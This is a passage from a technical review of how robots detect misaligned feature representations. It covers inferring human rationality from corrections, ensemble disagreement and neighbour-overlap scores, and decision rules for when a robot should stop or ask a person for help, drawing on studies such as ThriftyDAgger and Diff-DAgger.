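$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^{T}\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{\bar x}e^{-\beta\,\theta^{T}\Phi(\bar x)}}$$

Φ(x) lists the trajectory's feature values, θ holds their weights, and θᵀΦ(x) is the trajectory's cost. β describes how reliably the person chooses low-cost trajectories. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the lowest-cost trajectory.

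Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance and inferred only the weights. Bobu and colleagues infer both with Bayes' rule. If no weights make the person's choice look close to optimal, the best explanation is that the person chose almost at random, so the inferred β is low. The weight vector θ must have a fixed length, because doubling θ and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose the cup robot has features for path length and height above the table, but none for the laptop. The cup can take three paths:

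| Path | Length cost | Height cost | Passes over the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Low | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Detour | 1 | 1 | No |

The robot considers two weightings, all on length or all on height, and three values of β (0, 1 and 5). It initially treats all six combinations as equally likely. Then the owner pushes the cup onto the detour. Under either weighting, one path has a cost of 0 and the other two, including the detour, have a cost of 1. The probability of the detour is therefore e^(−β)/(1 + 2e^(−β)), which is 33% for β = 0, 21% for β = 1 and 0.7% for β = 5.

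Bayes' rule now gives the three values of β probabilities of 60%, 38% and 1%. The two weightings are still equally likely, so the robot has learned nothing false about length or height. If the owner pushes the cup onto the detour on three deliveries, the probability of β = 0 rises to 80%. If the owner instead pushes it onto the low path three times, the robot is 96% sure that the owner cares about height, and β = 5 has a probability of 78%.

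This signal works even in a familiar scene. It can also reveal a change of owner, which ensemble disagreement cannot do while the scene and the networks stay the same. But as with the online check on observed drivers, the evidence is available only after a person acts. If the owner is in another room, nobody pushes the cup away from the keyboard, and the robot gets no signal.

### Experiments with a missing feature

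Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 weightings of these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and used 1,500 sampled trajectories to approximate the sum in the formula.

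When people were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weighting. The other two passed too close to the laptop. When people were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low under every weighting.

A correction during a delivery needs a faster calculation, because the robot has to react while the person is still pushing. Bobu and colleagues had introduced this case in a 2018 conference paper. The robot compares the actual push u_H with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount:

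$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here k is the number of components of a push and λ is the weight the person gives to their own effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and the owner pushes with 4 units of force sideways, away from the laptop, and 1 unit down by accident. A push of 1 unit straight down would have changed the height just as much, so the difference in the formula is 17 − 1 = 16. If the owner pushes 4 units down and 1 sideways, the difference is 17 − 16 = 1, and the estimate of β is 16 times as high.

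Another 12 people each gave single pushes to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body or its angle. Bobu and colleagues then analysed the same recordings with different feature lists. The estimated β was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). The comparison is clean because both conditions used the same people and pushes, but a difference in averages does not show how often the robot would misjudge a single push.

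In the final study, 12 people corrected the robot while it learned. One version treated every push as fully informative. The other learned in proportion to the probability that its features explained the push. When the feature was missing, the second version ended with feature values closer to the intended ones (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). When the robot had the feature, the versions did not differ significantly, so the caution did little harm. Participants did not rate either version as better at completing or understanding the task. This makes sense, because a low β keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't supply the missing feature.

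In these experiments, the researchers created misalignment by shortening the robot's feature list, which left the scene just as familiar to the robot. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would therefore have missed every case. This shows that using unfamiliar input to detect a misaligned representation can fail, but not how often it fails in homes, where nobody deliberately chose the missing features.

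### A clumsy person or a missing feature

Bobu and Peng name three situations in which a robot can misdiagnose misalignment. In one, the person's input is only noisy. A low β means the person's choice looks nearly random given the robot's features, but a clumsy push also looks random.

Careful demonstrations can look like poor ones if the robot's model of how people move is wrong. In one of the demonstration experiments, Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table at every point of the path, so the path with the lowest total dropped to the table at once and then ran along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually. One such demonstration left several weightings plausible even though the robot had the right feature, and identifying that feature took all 12 demonstrations together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge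 that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human behaviour.

More demonstrations average out the noise, but as Bobu and Peng point out, a robot that must decide during a delivery has only a few pushes to judge from. Ensemble disagreement about the scene might help in some cases because it doesn't depend on how the person pushes. If the robot meets its first laptop, and disagreement is high while β is low, a missing feature becomes more plausible than a clumsy owner. If the laptop was in all the training scenes, disagreement is low whether a feature is missing or the owner is clumsy, so it doesn't help tell which is true.

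People may also care about a feature and neglect it while demonstrating. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature i its own β_i, which describes how consistently the person attended to it:

$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\phi_i(x)\Big)$$

In this version θ holds rewards instead of costs, so there is no minus sign. Only the product β_iθ_i affects the probability. If that product is near zero for laptop distance, the demonstrations can't show whether the owner doesn't care about the laptop (θ_i ≈ 0) or was busy keeping the cup upright (β_i ≈ 0).

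The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If the cup's tilt stays between 2 and 4 degrees while its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, the person probably controlled the tilt and not the distance. A variance that is large for one feature may be small for another, so the robot compares each variance with those of simulated trajectories that did or did not optimize the feature. A language model supplies a prior for which features are likely to matter. The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.

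Merker and colleagues report that these targeted questions recovered people's preferences significantly better than random questions or extra demonstrations alone. However, the method assumes that laptop distance is already on the robot's list of candidate features, so it can find a feature the robot has neglected but not one that is missing from the list.

### A badly learned feature or a missing one

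The second misdiagnosis occurs when a robot has the right feature but learned it poorly. If a laptop-distance feature works only where the laptop stood in training, it explains a push near a new laptop position no better than having no feature would, so the estimate of β is low in both cases. A robot that always responds to a low estimate by learning a new feature will end up with one for every place the laptop has stood, and the extra features make spurious correlations more likely.

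Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to distinguish the two. It starts when an object has moved since training and a push near its new position gives a low β. The robot then takes these steps:

- It shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back to where the object stood in training.
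- For each feature, it computes the smallest push that would have produced the same change there, and from this a new β.
- If β is now high for some feature, that feature belongs to the object, and the robot moves the feature along with it.
- If β is low for every feature, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it.

One example uses a simulated arm, a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero along the planned and corrected paths, so neither could explain the person's push. After the shift, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The smallest push that explained the change through the laptop feature equaled the person's actual push, which gives a high β. For the vase feature, the smallest such push was zero.

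This is a single worked case and doesn't measure a success rate. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time, and its threshold for a high β needs tuning. Lourenço and colleagues address features that are wrong because they are attached to an old position, but not those that are wrong because there was too little training data. The method works with new objects only if they should be treated like an object from training.

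Ensemble disagreement could be more useful for this diagnosis than for the others. If a robot learned each feature with its own small ensemble, the members of the laptop-distance ensemble would probably disagree at positions where the person had given no examples. High disagreement would suggest collecting more data for that feature. A missing feature would have no ensemble, so it couldn't produce this signal. But the members of a feature's ensemble might all extrapolate in the same wrong way and therefore agree. None of these studies tested the idea.

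### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

In the third misdiagnosis, the robot lacks the feature but explains the person's input with a different one, so β is high even though the robot is wrong. Suppose a vase stands beside the laptop and the robot has a feature for distance from the vase. The detour incurs no penalty on that feature, so the feature explains the owner's push perfectly. If the owner later moves the vase to a shelf, the robot will avoid the shelf and carry the coffee over the keyboard.

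Bobu and colleagues repeated the task of keeping the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, but with the person in a different place. Some of the 12 participants happened to choose paths that also avoided the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the participant cared about the laptop. Other participants chose paths that ignored the laptop, and when the robot considered all 12 together, its confidence fell, although it still somewhat favoured the laptop explanation.

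An ensemble has the same weakness if it lacks the same feature. Networks that receive the distance from the vase but not from the laptop will all attribute the pushes to the vase. If they receive both distances, they may weight them differently, as in the desk lamp example, and some disagreement should appear once the vase and the laptop are apart. So disagreement could expose a wrong explanation only if the networks also have the features needed for the right one.

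*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) lists correct behaviour for the wrong internal reasons as a misalignment risk, because it makes later failures hard to anticipate. The formula for a push implies that this risk grows with the size of the representation. On a seven-joint arm, a push has seven components. If the robot had seven independent features, then for small pushes only the actual push could produce exactly the observed changes in all of them. The smallest explanation u\* would equal u_H, and the estimated β would be infinite for any push.

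Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each feature because people often change several features by accident. This also avoids the infinite estimate. But they regard the general problem as fundamental, because if the representation is flexible enough, some weighting will explain almost any single input. Only many varied inputs can show that no weighting explains them all. Most of their experiments used three or fewer features, whereas an embedding in a current robot can have hundreds of dimensions.

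### Comparing embeddings by their neighbours

A robot that uses embeddings can't measure ensemble disagreement by how far apart its encoders' embeddings of a scene are, because separately trained encoders have no common coordinates. Suppose one encoder represents a mug as (3, 4), and a second is the same except that it rotates everything by 90 degrees, so the mug becomes (−4, 3). The two points are about 7.1 apart, even though the encoders carry exactly the same information. An output layer that reads the first coordinate of the first embedding and one that reads the second coordinate of the second embedding both predict 3.

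Park, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models* that the variance between embeddings can be arbitrarily large while the predictions built on them agree perfectly. The alignment score ψ avoids this problem by first finding the best linear map between two representations, but it requires the person's representation for comparison. Seo and colleagues' predictors also avoided it, because they all predicted points in a single encoder's space.

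Park and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each encoder, they find the k reference images nearest to the new image in that encoder's space. The score is the average overlap between these sets. If the three nearest neighbours of an octopus mug are a mug, a jug and a bowl for one encoder, and a mug, a jug and a toy squid for another, the encoders share two of four distinct neighbours, an overlap of 0.5. Rotating an encoder's space doesn't change which images are near each other, so it doesn't affect the score.

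The justification is a bound on how much predictions can differ. Suppose some reference image lies within a distance ε of the new image in every encoder's space, and no output layer changes its answer by more than L per unit of distance. Let σ_r be the standard deviation of the predictions for the reference image. Then the standard deviation for the new image is at most

$$\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon+\sigma_r$$

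With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ_r = 0.05, this is about 0.19. The shared neighbour is an anchor because the output layers have already adapted to each encoder's coordinates there.

Park and colleagues trained ten encoders for each combination of three label-free training methods, two network sizes and three collections of small photographs. They defined an embedding's reliability as its average performance when simple output layers used it to distinguish pairs of classes. They then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well each score ranked images by reliability.

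| Score | Kendall's τ, same image collection | Kendall's τ, encoders trained on another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Variance between embeddings | −0.20 to 0.14 | −0.22 to 0.02 |

Neighbour overlap was always positively related to reliability, but not strongly. A τ of 0.42 means the score puts about 71% of pairs of images in the right order, and a τ of 0.17 about 59%. Raw variance often ranked the images the wrong way round. For encoders trained on another collection, the length of the embedding vector, a much simpler score, did about as well as neighbour overlap.

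Raw variance was still useful for ranking the three training methods for a given image. With the smaller networks, it did this better than neighbour overlap, with τ between 0.62 and 0.90 against 0.23 to 0.48. Park and colleagues suggest that the arbitrary differences in coordinates are about equally large for each training method, so they cancel out in the comparison.

Neighbour overlap, like disagreement, can't reveal a feature that every encoder lacks. The bound doesn't help either, because it limits how much the predictions differ, not how wrong they are.

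### Leaving the detection to the person

In the most recent work, the person notices the misalignment and the robot identifies what kind it is. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to revise a robot's feature list after a spoken or written correction. If the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model checks whether the existing features already cover the complaint. If not, it adds a feature for distance from the laptop and writes the code to compute it. It can then broaden the feature to all electronics and remove features that don't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

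A person who pushes a robot away from a laptop may care about the laptop, the vase or their own sleeve. Their words can specify that it is the laptop, which neither a disagreement score nor β can do. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX reached between 91% and 100% of the best possible reward, compared with between 59% and 100% for a method that could only add features. The 12 participants in a user study also rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for understanding their intent (p = 0.006).

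The study did not test whether people notice misalignment on their own. The researchers told participants which preference to teach and showed them a simulation with the robot's path next to the correct one. An owner at home has no correct path for comparison and may not be watching. The method also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely held preferences but not for unusual ones.

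### Disagreement against a known representation error

None of these studies measured ensemble disagreement in a robot with a known missing feature, and no such measurement appears to have been published. Among the nearest results, Park and colleagues compared disagreement between encoders with the quality of their embeddings, but on photographs and without a person's preferences. The experiments with world models and large policies compared disagreement with task failure, which can have many causes besides a missing feature.

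Researchers could base the missing experiment on the recordings of Bobu and colleagues. They could train two ensembles on the same pushes, one with the laptop feature and one without it, and test both in familiar scenes and in scenes with new objects. They would know in advance which of the four conditions involve a misaligned representation, and could count the alarms from disagreement and from β in each. The experiment would not measure how often each condition occurs in real homes.

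## Deciding whether to act, stop or ask for help

A robot would need a rule for acting on ensemble disagreement even if an engineer knew exactly how often disagreement precedes a failure. The rule has to weigh the damage from a failure, such as spilled coffee, against the trouble of asking for help, such as calling the owner from another room.

### Weighing an interruption against a failure

Let p be the probability that the robot will fail if it carries on, given its disagreement score. If help always prevents the failure, the robot should ask when

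$$p\,C_{\text{fail}} > C_{\text{ask}}$$

where C_fail is the cost of a failure and C_ask the cost of asking. In other words, it should ask when a failure costs more than 1/p times as much as a question.

Suppose 10% of runs would fail without help. Suppose also that the detector raises an alarm in 63% of those runs and raises none in 81% of the rest, which are the average rates that Römer and colleagues' results imply for their ensembles. In 1,000 runs, it would raise 63 alarms for the 100 that would fail and 171 for the 900 that would succeed. So 63 of the 234 alarms, or 27%, would come before a failure. Of the 766 runs without an alarm, 37 would fail, or 4.8%.

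After an alarm, the robot should therefore ask for help if the penalty for a failure is more than about 3.7 times the penalty for asking. Without an alarm, it should ask only if the ratio is more than about 20.7. Disagreement affects the decision only when the ratio is between these two values. The table shows the total penalty over 100 runs, counting each question as 1.

| Cost of a failure | Never ask | Ask after an alarm | Always ask |
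|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 34.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 60.4 | 100 |
| 50 | 500 | 208.4 | 100 |

Ruining a laptop is probably far worse than asking 20 questions, so a robot with these error rates should ask before every delivery, even when the members agree. The owner would then gain little from having the robot carry the coffee. Still, asking every time is the only one of the three policies that protects a laptop that was in every training scene, because the members agree about it.

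The bounds also depend on the failure rate. If a share f of runs would fail, they are

$$1+\frac{1-f}{f}\cdot\frac{0.19}{0.63}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\frac{1-f}{f}\cdot\frac{0.81}{0.37}$$

| Runs that would fail | Ask after an alarm if a failure costs more than | Ask after silence if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.8 | 108 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 20.7 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 6.1 |

The right response to an alarm depends on how often the robot fails, even if the detector is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose a failure is 10 times as bad as asking a question. The robot should then ignore its alarms in a familiar house where 2% of runs fail, but ask every time in a new house where 30% fail. In practice, the detector's error rates would probably change in the new house too.

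Which detector is better can also depend on how bad a failure is compared with asking for help. In Römer and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, the novelty detector logpZO caught more failures than disagreement but raised many more false alarms. At a failure rate of 10%, disagreement is the better alarm unless a failure is more than about 12 times as bad as a question, in which case logpZO is better.

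The bounds assume that help always works and that an answer has no later use, but in practice help sometimes fails and an answer can serve as training data. If help prevents only half of the failures, both bounds double. If a demonstration prevents enough later mistakes to offset half the cost of asking, both bounds halve.

### Repeated checks

The 81% in the example describes whole runs, but a robot usually calculates disagreement at every step. Suppose each step of a good run has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the steps are independent, a run of 200 steps has at least one false alarm with probability

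$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

If the 200 steps in a run were independent, an engineer who wants false alarms in only 5% of good runs would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900 per step. But successive camera frames look alike, so their scores rise and fall together. If the steps behaved like 20 independent blocks, the 1% rate would cause an alarm in 18% of good runs. The engineer would have to record whole runs to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

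Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a failure monitor on a vision-language-action model. The monitor, a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations, ranked steps shortly before a failure above earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. They set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with normal images. Warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps in those runs, but they came in short bursts, averaging 3.3 separate warnings per run. The policy failed in 43% of runs with normal images, so some of the warnings may have been justified. Even so, an owner who had to respond to three warnings per delivery would probably switch the monitor off.

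The usual remedy is to set the threshold on whole runs. The engineer records the highest score in each good run and picks a threshold that few of these peaks exceed. Conformal prediction gives the exact rule for choosing it. This method accounts for correlation between steps without modeling it. However, a single noisy peak can push the threshold up, so Seo and colleagues chose a rule that tolerates some alarms in a normal run.

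Another drawback is the amount of data required. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) compared several alarms for robots that learn from human help. They left three methods out of their real-robot tests because those methods needed fresh runs for recalibration or retraining after every policy update, and calibration on 20 runs was highly unstable. A robot that learns from its owner's corrections has the same problem, because each round of training changes the scores.

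An engineer can also require several high scores in a row before raising an alarm. If steps are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, two consecutive false alarms occur in only about 2% of 200-step runs. Correlation between steps weakens this protection, and waiting for a second high score delays every correct alarm.

### Handing control to a person

In *interactive imitation learning*, a person takes over during a run and the robot trains on what the person does. Menda and colleagues' experiments with EnsembleDAgger compared ensemble disagreement with a simpler rule that lets the learner act whenever its action is close to the expert's.

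On the inverted pendulum, the simpler rule often let the learner act in dangerous states where its action happened to match the expert's. A rule based only on the variance among ten networks kept the learner near states it had trained on. With fixed thresholds, the variance rule had no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds. The simpler rule had failures at both of its settings, and the stricter setting reduced them but made the learner worse.

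The expert in these experiments was a control program that supplied an action at every step. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that this avoids the delay of a human decision. But because interventions took none of a person's time, the experiments don't show whether the alarms would justify interrupting someone. Menda and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats safety and familiarity as the same thing, and that some tasks have bottlenecks where even a good expert must pass close to danger.

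*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of risk to deal with such bottlenecks. A separate network learns the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal from the current state, and risk is one minus this value. The robot asks for help if either the ensemble's variance or the risk is too high. To avoid switching back and forth, it resumes control only when its action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below its median.

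The user chooses how often the robot may request help, such as on 1% of steps, and the method sets each threshold at the matching percentile of past scores, so the user doesn't have to tune the thresholds by hand. In the main experiment, variance triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

That experiment used a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method started from 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods continued for 10,000 steps with a person available to help. In the table, interventions and human actions are averages per successful training episode.

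| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | none | none | 24% | not tested |
| SafeDAgger: predicted gap from the person's action | 3.9 | 20 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger: person watches and decides | 1.5 | 20 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| Disagreement only | 1.0 | 8 | 49% | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 0.8 | 35 | 49% | 12 of 20 |
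| ThriftyDAgger: both | 0.9 | 44 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

A robot that asked for help based on ensemble disagreement alone succeeded twice as often as one trained only on demonstrations, with about one interruption per episode. Adding risk as a second reason to ask raised the success rate by another 24 percentage points, but it also gave the robot more than five times as many human actions to learn from. The extra data can't fully explain the improvement, because the version that used risk alone received nearly as much and did no better than the version that used disagreement alone.

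Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

$$B=C\,(L+I)$$

where C is the number of interventions, I the number of human actions in each, and L the time lost in switching attention, measured in steps. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less work than SafeDAgger if a switch costs more than about 8 steps. Compared with disagreement alone it is less work only if a switch costs more than about 325 steps, almost twice the maximum length of an episode. Its advantage over disagreement alone is therefore in what the robot learns.

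On a real surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with help. A method in which a person watches the robot and decides when to intervene succeeded in 10 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with help, and it used a similar number of interventions.

Li and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on four real tasks with a large pre-trained policy and got weaker results. It often raised alarms during successful runs, particularly in the early rounds. After two rounds of training, its success rates ranged from 25% to 80%. Their own method, which monitors progress on the task, ranged from 40% to 90% and did better on three of the four tasks. Each rate comes from only 20 runs.

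They also compared the methods by *return on human effort*, which is the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of episodes with an intervention. In the last round, ThriftyDAgger scored 0.42 to 0.56 and their method scored 0.59 to 0.77. This measure penalizes failure only lightly. A robot that asks for help in every episode and always succeeds scores 0.5, while one that never asks and fails a third of the time scores 0.67. The first robot is clearly better when a failure could do damage, such as spilling coffee on a laptop.

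### Several valid actions

Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly has one way of acting in each situation. If there are several, as when the arm may pass the laptop on either side, ensemble members can disagree even though each is right. If half choose a path 10 centimetres to the left and half choose one 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 square centimetres. The alarm is justified if the robot follows the average path, which crosses the keyboard, but false if it follows a single member's path.

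Raising the threshold to silence such alarms can make the robot miss failures. Suppose 5% of the training scenes are forks like this one with a variance of 100, the other training scenes have variances below 4, and an unfamiliar scene has a variance of 30. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training variances is then 100, so the robot carries on in the unfamiliar scene.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, tested this with a simulated arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The demonstrations came either from one expert program that tended to turn the block counter-clockwise or from two that tended to turn it in opposite directions. The researchers trained each policy until it succeeded about half the time, then ran it 100 times without help and recorded whether an alarm went off.

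The proposed alarm needs only one policy, a diffusion policy, which learns to remove noise from demonstrated movements. The robot plans a movement, adds random noise to it many times and measures how badly the policy removes that noise. A plan to turn the block either way should give a low error if both ways occurred in training. The comparison methods used the variance among five such policies, with or without ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate.

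| | One expert: failures caught | One expert: successes passed | Two experts: failures caught | Two experts: successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance | 100% | 11% | 29% | 90% |
| Variance and risk | 100% | 2% | 58% | 66% |
| Noise-removal error | 83% | 92% | 100% | 52% |

With one expert, the ensemble raised an alarm in 89% of successful runs, so an alarm was almost no evidence of failure. With two experts, it missed 71% of failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the diverging routes in the training data raised the variance and made the ensemble insensitive to unfamiliar states. This is the threshold problem again, and the explanation is reasonable, but the two tests also used different settings. The one-expert test set the threshold at the 99th percentile and raised an alarm after one high score, while the two-expert test used the 90th percentile and required two high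 scores in a row. The number of experts can't be the only cause of the change from false alarms to missed failures.

The poor alarms also affected learning. Lee and colleagues gave every method the same number of expert demonstrations and measured how often the final policy succeeded from camera images:

| Training | Stacking | Pushing, one expert | Pushing, two experts | Plugging in a charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
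| Demonstrations only | 85% | 72% | 71% | 49% |
| Ensemble variance | 83% | 81% | 59% | 37% |
| Variance and risk | 86% | 81% | 68% | 47% |
| Noise-removal error | 94% | 87% | 79% | 84% |

On three of the four tasks, asking for help when the ensemble disagreed worked worse than never asking. The exception was pushing with one expert, where disagreement triggered a request in nearly every run. Lee and colleagues argue that during training a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, because an unnecessary demonstration still provides training data, whereas a robot that fails without asking drifts into states that don't matter for the task. Once the robot is working in a home, which error is worse depends on how the decision rule weights them.

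These results don't count against every form of disagreement. Römer and colleagues' velocity-field disagreement avoids the problem of several routes, and apparently nobody has tested it directly against the noise-removal error. Li and colleagues found that the noise-removal error also raised frequent alarms during successful runs on their real robot.

### Late alarms

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Lee and colleagues describe a plugging run in which the charger began to slip from the gripper. With the noise-removal error as its signal, the robot asked for help at 9.1 seconds, while it still held the charger. With variance and risk, it asked at 14.7 seconds, after dropping the charger. With variance alone, it never asked, and the run timed out at 25 seconds.

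Late alarms raise the lower bound in the decision rule. Suppose a third of the 63 correct alarms in the first example come too late. The robot still interrupts someone 234 times in 1,000 runs, but help prevents only 42 failures. Asking after an alarm is then worthwhile only if a failure is more than 5.6 times as bad as a question, up from 3.7 times.

An engineer can often get earlier alarms by accepting more false ones. Li and colleagues' monitor uses a pre-trained model to estimate progress on the task from video, and raises an alarm when progress falls or stalls. On one simulated task, it could raise the alarm after an average of 18% of the time limit with a balanced accuracy of 80%, or after 39% with a balanced accuracy of 95%. Its best balanced accuracy was at least 96% on all four simulated tasks, better than any method they compared it with.

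But such a monitor can respond only after something has begun to go wrong, which Li and colleagues say limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo. It is also unlikely to help with a misaligned representation, because a robot that carries coffee over a keyboard still makes steady progress towards the table.

Disagreement can in principle give an earlier warning than lost progress, because the ensemble members may already differ about a plan before the robot carries it out. Seo and colleagues used it this way by having the robot avoid actions with high predicted disagreement. A practical design might use both signals, with the robot taking a minor precaution such as slowing down when the members disagree, and calling a person when it loses progress.

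### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can be dangerous, but the decision rule has so far treated it as safe. If the alarm goes off while the cup is above the laptop, a robot that freezes will hold the coffee over the keyboard until someone arrives. A car that stops in fast traffic may cause a collision, and an inverted pendulum falls over if its controller stops to wait for help.

Let p_go be the probability of failure if the robot carries on and p_stop the probability of an equally costly failure while it waits. Stopping to ask is then worthwhile only if

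$$(p_{\text{go}}-p_{\text{stop}})\,C_{\text{fail}} > C_{\text{ask}}$$

If the chance of failure is 27% when the robot carries on (p_go) and 10% when it stops to ask for help (p_stop), stopping is worthwhile only if a failure is at least about 5.9 times as bad as asking. The threshold would be 3.7 if stopping carried no risk. If waiting is as risky as carrying on, the robot should not stop, however high the disagreement. It needs some other safe action, such as moving the cup back the way it came and setting it down.

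That fallback must not depend on the part of the representation that caused the alarm. Retracing a path the robot has just safely travelled requires little understanding of the scene. To find a clear patch of table, however, the robot has to recognize what is on the table, and a robot with no feature for laptops might put the cup down on one.

A safe fallback can also make the robot useless, like the controller that kept Contreras and colleagues' most cautious car from reaching its goal. The comparison should therefore include the harm from delay as well as the harm from an accident.

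### How operators respond to alarms

In the first example, there are 2.7 false alarms for every correct one. A person who learns that most alarms are false may start to answer them late or not at all. If the owner ignores half of the alarms at random, the share of failures caught in time falls from 63% to about 32%, even though the detector is no worse.

The timing and choice of alerts seem to matter to the people who receive them. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor site. They also had to check the robot's labels for objects it had detected, so they couldn't watch its movements all the time. Each person completed a ten-minute session with no alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules and one with alerts from a learned policy.

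The fixed rules raised an alert if the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The other policy learned from past missions to ask for help when the robot was unlikely to make progress by itself and a person's help was likely to be useful.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
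| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, people explored more and reported less work, although they received over a third fewer alerts. Several said that alerts were most useful when they were focused on the other task. People's trust in the robot and their ratings of how useful the alerts were did not differ significantly between the policies.

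The learned policy did not use ensemble disagreement, but it shows a limit of disagreement scores. A high score can mean that the robot doesn't know what to do, but it doesn't indicate whether the person does. Jiang and colleagues cite alert fatigue as a reason for their work, but three ten-minute sessions are too short to show whether people would start to ignore a robot after weeks of false alarms.

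The number of robots a person supervises also matters. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated arms while playing a card-matching game. On average, participants using ThriftyDAgger intervened 7.9 times and found 33 pairs of cards, while the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With SafeDAgger, participants intervened 22.1 times and found 17.7 pairs, while the robots completed 3.0 tasks. When participants watched all three arms and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks. These results show that well-chosen requests help, but the study didn't test disagreement alone, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the ensemble.

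### What records from working robots would need to contain

None of these studies compares disagreement with outcomes in a deployed fleet of robots. Hoque and colleagues say the problem is immediate for Plus One Robotics and Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, but their own fleet was simulated. The decision rule needs failure rates from the place where the robot is used, and a log of human takeovers alone does not provide them.

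Once a person takes over, no one can observe whether the robot would have failed on its own. If a person steps in after each of the 234 alarms in the first example, the engineer can't tell from the log which 63 interventions prevented a failure and which 171 were unnecessary. She can still count the failures that occur without an alarm, so she can estimate the upper bound in the rule but not the lower one.

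One solution is to record the alarms for a while without acting on them, as Lee and colleagues did in their 100 runs. Another is to replay the same situation with and without help, as Jiang and colleagues did in simulation for 40 randomly chosen states. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more after an intervention than when it continued alone. That difference is the benefit of asking, which the decision rule weighs against the burden of asking. Nobody can replay a delivery in a home, but the robot could ignore a random share of its alarms while it carries an empty cup, as long as the empty cup doesn't change the ensemble's disagreement.
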